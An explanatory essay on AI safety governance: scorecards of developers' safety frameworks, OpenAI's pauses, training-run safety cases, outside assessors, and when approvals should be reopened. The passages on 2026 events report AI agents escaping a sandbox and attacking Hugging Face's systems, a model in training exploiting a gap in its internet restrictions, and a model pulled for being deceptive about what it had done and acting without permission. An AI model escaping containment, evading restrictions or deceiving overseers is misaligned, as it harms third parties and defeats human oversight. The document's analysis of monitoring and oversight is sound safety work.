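The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent on these, for an overall score of 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing approach to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a lot by adopting competitors' approaches.

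Monitoring after release belongs to the group on treating risks, along with security, safeguards against misuse and checks that the safeguards work. The group's median score was 21 percent, and scores ranged from 5 percent for xAI to 41 percent for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues thought Meta's monitoring commitments were more detailed than those of Google DeepMind, whose framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Partly for this reason, Meta scored one point higher than DeepMind overall, although other published rankings put DeepMind well ahead.

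Developers scored worst on finding risks that nobody has listed yet. No framework scored above 10 percent, and most scored zero. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and never test for the kind of failure that eventually happens. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises without clear justification. For example, xAI dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version.

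The scores measure documents, so a company with careful staff but a short policy would do badly. They also depend on whether a commitment is present, whatever its quality, so a developer can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The results are already out of date for Anthropic, which has since replaced the policy they assessed, and for OpenAI, which published its governance framework later.

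### Events that reopened OpenAI's judgements

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model during tests, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. The escape undermined every safety judgement that had assumed the sandboxes would hold, including judgements about models that nobody had changed. A rule that requires re-checking only when a model changes would not have led anyone to review those judgements.

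OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the decision was based partly on early evidence that another model, Astra, was likely to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said in August that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had also begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

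Some of OpenAI's new rules are much more exact than its old ones. They apply to training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as the model Sol. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when monitoring raises a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

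Evidence from use has reopened other judgements too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. When employees began using it, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from those failures and improved its monitoring before allowing limited use again. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September a model in training found a gap in the restrictions on internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

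Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission, according to reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. When OpenAI proposed its perplexity limits in November, it said one reason for common standards was that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

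California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both claims use laws that apply to any business. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

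### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that would cover frontier reinforcement learning runs. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The documents should explain how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, what contains the model, and how monitors will detect trouble.

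*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes several checks that the guidelines place on the people who write the case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. A dissent report resembles the counter-cases in the DeepMind review, but its author works for the same company and may find it hard to oppose a project that many colleagues want to finish.

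The guidelines also say what should reopen a case. If someone finds a new problem that may invalidate it, such as a security hole, the company should immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. A run should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In both cases, work would stop while people find out what went wrong. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings and the changes it has made.

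These triggers are close to those Barrett and colleagues asked for in their review of DeepMind's safety case. The triggers' main weakness is their scope. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, and outsiders cannot yet tell how often a leader has used the veto.

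OpenAI's account of its stage reviews, published on 18 November, covers more stages of a model's development and use. A model starts in research, moves to internal use by employees, and may then be released to the public. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move because the safety argument changes. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees give the model access to company code and messages, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls within each system, so evidence that the model was safe in a sandbox is not enough for this stage.

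But a stage review happens when a model moves to the next stage, and a model already open to the public has no stages left. After public release, OpenAI has to rely on its monitoring, the Preparedness Framework and its legal duties to reopen the judgement. Its advisory group and board committee "may" review and oversee decisions, so the published account does not guarantee that either will look at any particular decision.

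### Four outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

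| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with interviews mostly limited to approved staff |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | One run, though a broader study of monitoring may follow |
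| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for alignment, meaning whether models act as intended | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to reviewing a safety case. Apollo will examine claims that training gave models no incentive to undermine their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has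 refused to confirm something, as thezvi reports.

Critics say this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

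Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is in a legal dispute with OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

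The critics are right about the promise, because an employee can usually read messages, talk to colleagues and follow an unexpected lead, and these assessors mostly can't. Their work is still useful, since METR could find failures in the training run that OpenAI missed. Time may limit the assessors as much as access does. METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

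The biggest omission for re-checking is that none of the assessors will verify whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a point thezvi also makes. For example, nobody outside OpenAI will check whether staff pause a run when they can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results affect release decisions, which could fill part of the gap.

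### A model that changes after approval

Suppose a developer has signed the EU Code, falls under California's law and follows OpenAI's published policies. In January it releases a model with a safety case that includes these invented results:

- A curve fitted to smaller models predicted a score of 30 on a proxy test for weapons-related skills. The model scored 31, and the red line is 50.
- The model answered 10,000 test queries without a failure, which puts the failure rate below 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence.
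- A monitor caught 95 percent of the harmful requests in a test.

In March, the developer gives the model a tool for running code. In April, it releases a version trained with further reinforcement learning. By September, usage has grown from 10 million queries a month to 100 million.

| Change | EU Code | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Re-check before release if it materially changes what the model can do | New report if the developer counts it as a substantial modification | Re-check if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |
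| Further training | Re-check before release if it materially changes the model's abilities | New report if the developer counts it as a substantial modification | Safety case before a frontier run, and a re-check if abilities rise significantly |
| Ten times the users | Re-check if the change in use is material | No new report, because the model is the same | Re-check if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |

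The developer would find it hard to argue that the tool and the training were immaterial, so it should repeat its risk assessment in March and April. The growth in users could more easily go unnoticed, because it happens gradually and nobody has to approve it. In October, six months after the last update, the developer has to decide whether another is due. The model's capabilities haven't changed since April, so under OpenAI's wording the developer can skip the update unless someone decides that the extra use has materially increased the risk.

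That use has weakened the original claim, even if the failure rate is unchanged. A rate just under 0.0003 would mean about 3,000 failures a month in January but 30,000 in September. To bring the limit back to 3,000, the developer would need 100,000 test queries with no failures. None of these rules ties the size of the test to the number of users.

A full re-check could also leave the fitted curve uncorrected. Suppose the model scores 44 after further training. That is still below the red line, so the developer can record the score and keep using the model. But the curve had predicted 30, and none of the rules requires anyone to explain the 14-point difference or stop using the curve. If the curve predicts 38 for the next model, similar training could raise that model's score to 52, above the red line.

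The other results no longer fit the system either. The developer ran its 10,000 test queries before the model could run code, so the results give no upper bound on the rate of failures that involve running code. The monitor may also be worse at recognising harmful code than harmful requests. A thorough assessment would repeat both tests, but the rules set no minimum detection rate for the monitor and no date for measuring it again. The rules also don't expressly require the developer to run next year's tests on this year's model. The Code comes closest to requiring this, because better evaluation methods can be a reason to update a report.

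The developer could close many of these gaps itself. Under its governance framework, OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. The developer could do the same, stating the conditions as numbers and named features. For example, its safety case could lapse if use exceeds 20 million queries a month, if the model gets a tool that was not in the tests, or if its score differs from the curve's prediction by more than five points. The case would then have reopened as soon as traffic doubled, in March because of the new tool, and in April because of the score of 44.
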